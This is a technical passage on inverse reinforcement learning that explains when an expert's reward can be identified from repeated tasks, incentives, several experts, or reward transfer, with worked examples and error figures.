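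Another assumption is that the expert has the same weights everywhere. A driver may care less about jerk in a simulator than on a real road, and weights estimated from both kinds of recordings would then be a compromise between the two. Villin and colleagues show that if a single, slightly different set of weights explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the additional loss is of the same order as the expert's own. Their result does not cover preferences that change between environments.

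### Repeated tasks

The analyst can change the task instead of the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person's reward as the sum of an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy towards pedestrians, and a known part that depends on the task, such as a bonus for parking. It assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

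If the analyst can choose any task, they can find the unknown reward in each state by binary search. In every state, the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero, and the analyst adds a known bonus for staying. The person stays if the unknown reward is above the negative of the bonus and leaves if it is below, so each choice halves the range of possible values. One demonstration does this for all the states at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to estimate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Because the bonus is known, it also fixes the scale of the rewards, which ordinary demonstrations leave undetermined.

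The speed depends on the person never making mistakes. A softmax expert with a temperature of 1 chooses almost at random when the two options are nearly equal, so the analyst would need about 40,000 such choices per state to get a standard error of 0.01.

Amin and colleagues also let someone else choose the tasks. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. With d features scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, the agent needs at most

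2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

corrections, or 48 for two features and a tolerance of 0.1. But this does not guarantee accurate weights. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first correction forever and learn nothing more about them.

### When the environment cannot be changed

The analyst often cannot move the expert to a different environment but can still offer incentives. Amin and colleagues show that the accuracy of the weight estimates then depends on the spread of the features, defined as the smallest singular value of the matrix of the options' features after subtracting the average across options. If some combination of features is the same for every option, no incentive can reveal its weight. Their error bound is ten times larger for features correlated at 0.99 across the options than for uncorrelated features with the same standard deviations.

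Incentives help the lorry driver's analyst only moderately. With a temperature of 1, the distance weight equals the reward for dropping back, minus twice the reward for staying behind, plus twice the reward for overtaking smoothly, minus the reward for overtaking abruptly. The variance of its estimate is therefore

(1/p₁ + 4/p₂ + 4/p₃ + 1/p₄)/n,

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four manoeuvres in that order. With the driver's normal habits, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 6,600 recordings. The best possible bonuses would make the probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and even then it would take 3,600. About 510 choices between options that differ only by one unit of distance would be enough, but those require a different situation on the road. Money also works as a known bonus only if the analyst knows how much the driver values it.

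### Several experts

Demonstrations from other people can provide the variation that one person's behaviour lacks. Rolland and colleagues consider experts who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. One softmax expert's policy determines the reward up to an arbitrary function of the state. Two experts' policies must give the same reward, so their two unknown functions must satisfy a system of linear equations. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2S − 1.

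Two experts in the same environment can be enough to identify the reward if one discounts future rewards less than the other. In a grid with 100 states, changing only the discount factor identified the reward, and so did changing only the randomness of the movements. If the environment changes by itself, as financial markets do, a single expert who adapts to the changes provides the same information as several experts.

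If a state variable such as the weather evolves independently of everything else, no number of experts can fully identify an unrestricted reward, because their choices don't show how much they enjoy sunshine itself. This ambiguity may not harm prediction. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

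Restricting the reward to a few features can avoid the obstacle. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to three features (output, remaining capital and investment), the corresponding matrix had full rank (803), and they recovered the weights exactly. However, they used the experts' exact policies, and a rank test does not detect near-collinear features.

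### Moving a reward to a known environment

Sometimes the analyst has expert demonstrations from only one environment, but also has data without expert demonstrations from the environment where the reward will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to combine these data. The usual method estimates the reward, then treats that estimate as exact when planning for the new environment. The alternative solves the equations for both environments together.

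Errors in the estimated transitions affect both methods. Errors in fitting the expert's data also carry through the two-step method, while solving jointly cancels them to first order. Neither method can supply missing information about the reward, so the guarantees assume that the known average reward in each state determines the rest of the reward and that the expert's data cover the situations that matter in the new environment.

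Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 actions. They used 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment. The third method in the table starts from the two-step solution and learns a joint correction.

| Method | Squared error in state values | Squared error in the reward | Loss of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 83.4 | 5.6 | 0.171 |
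| Joint | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.168 |
| Two-step with joint correction | 6.4 | 18.6 | 0.168 |

Solving jointly reduced the error in the state values by 92% but reduced the policy's loss by less than 2%. A policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare with each other, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change it. The reward estimates from the joint method and the corrected two-step method differed in squared error by a factor of almost four, yet the resulting policies performed equally well. So good performance in one new environment is still weak evidence that the estimated reward is right.
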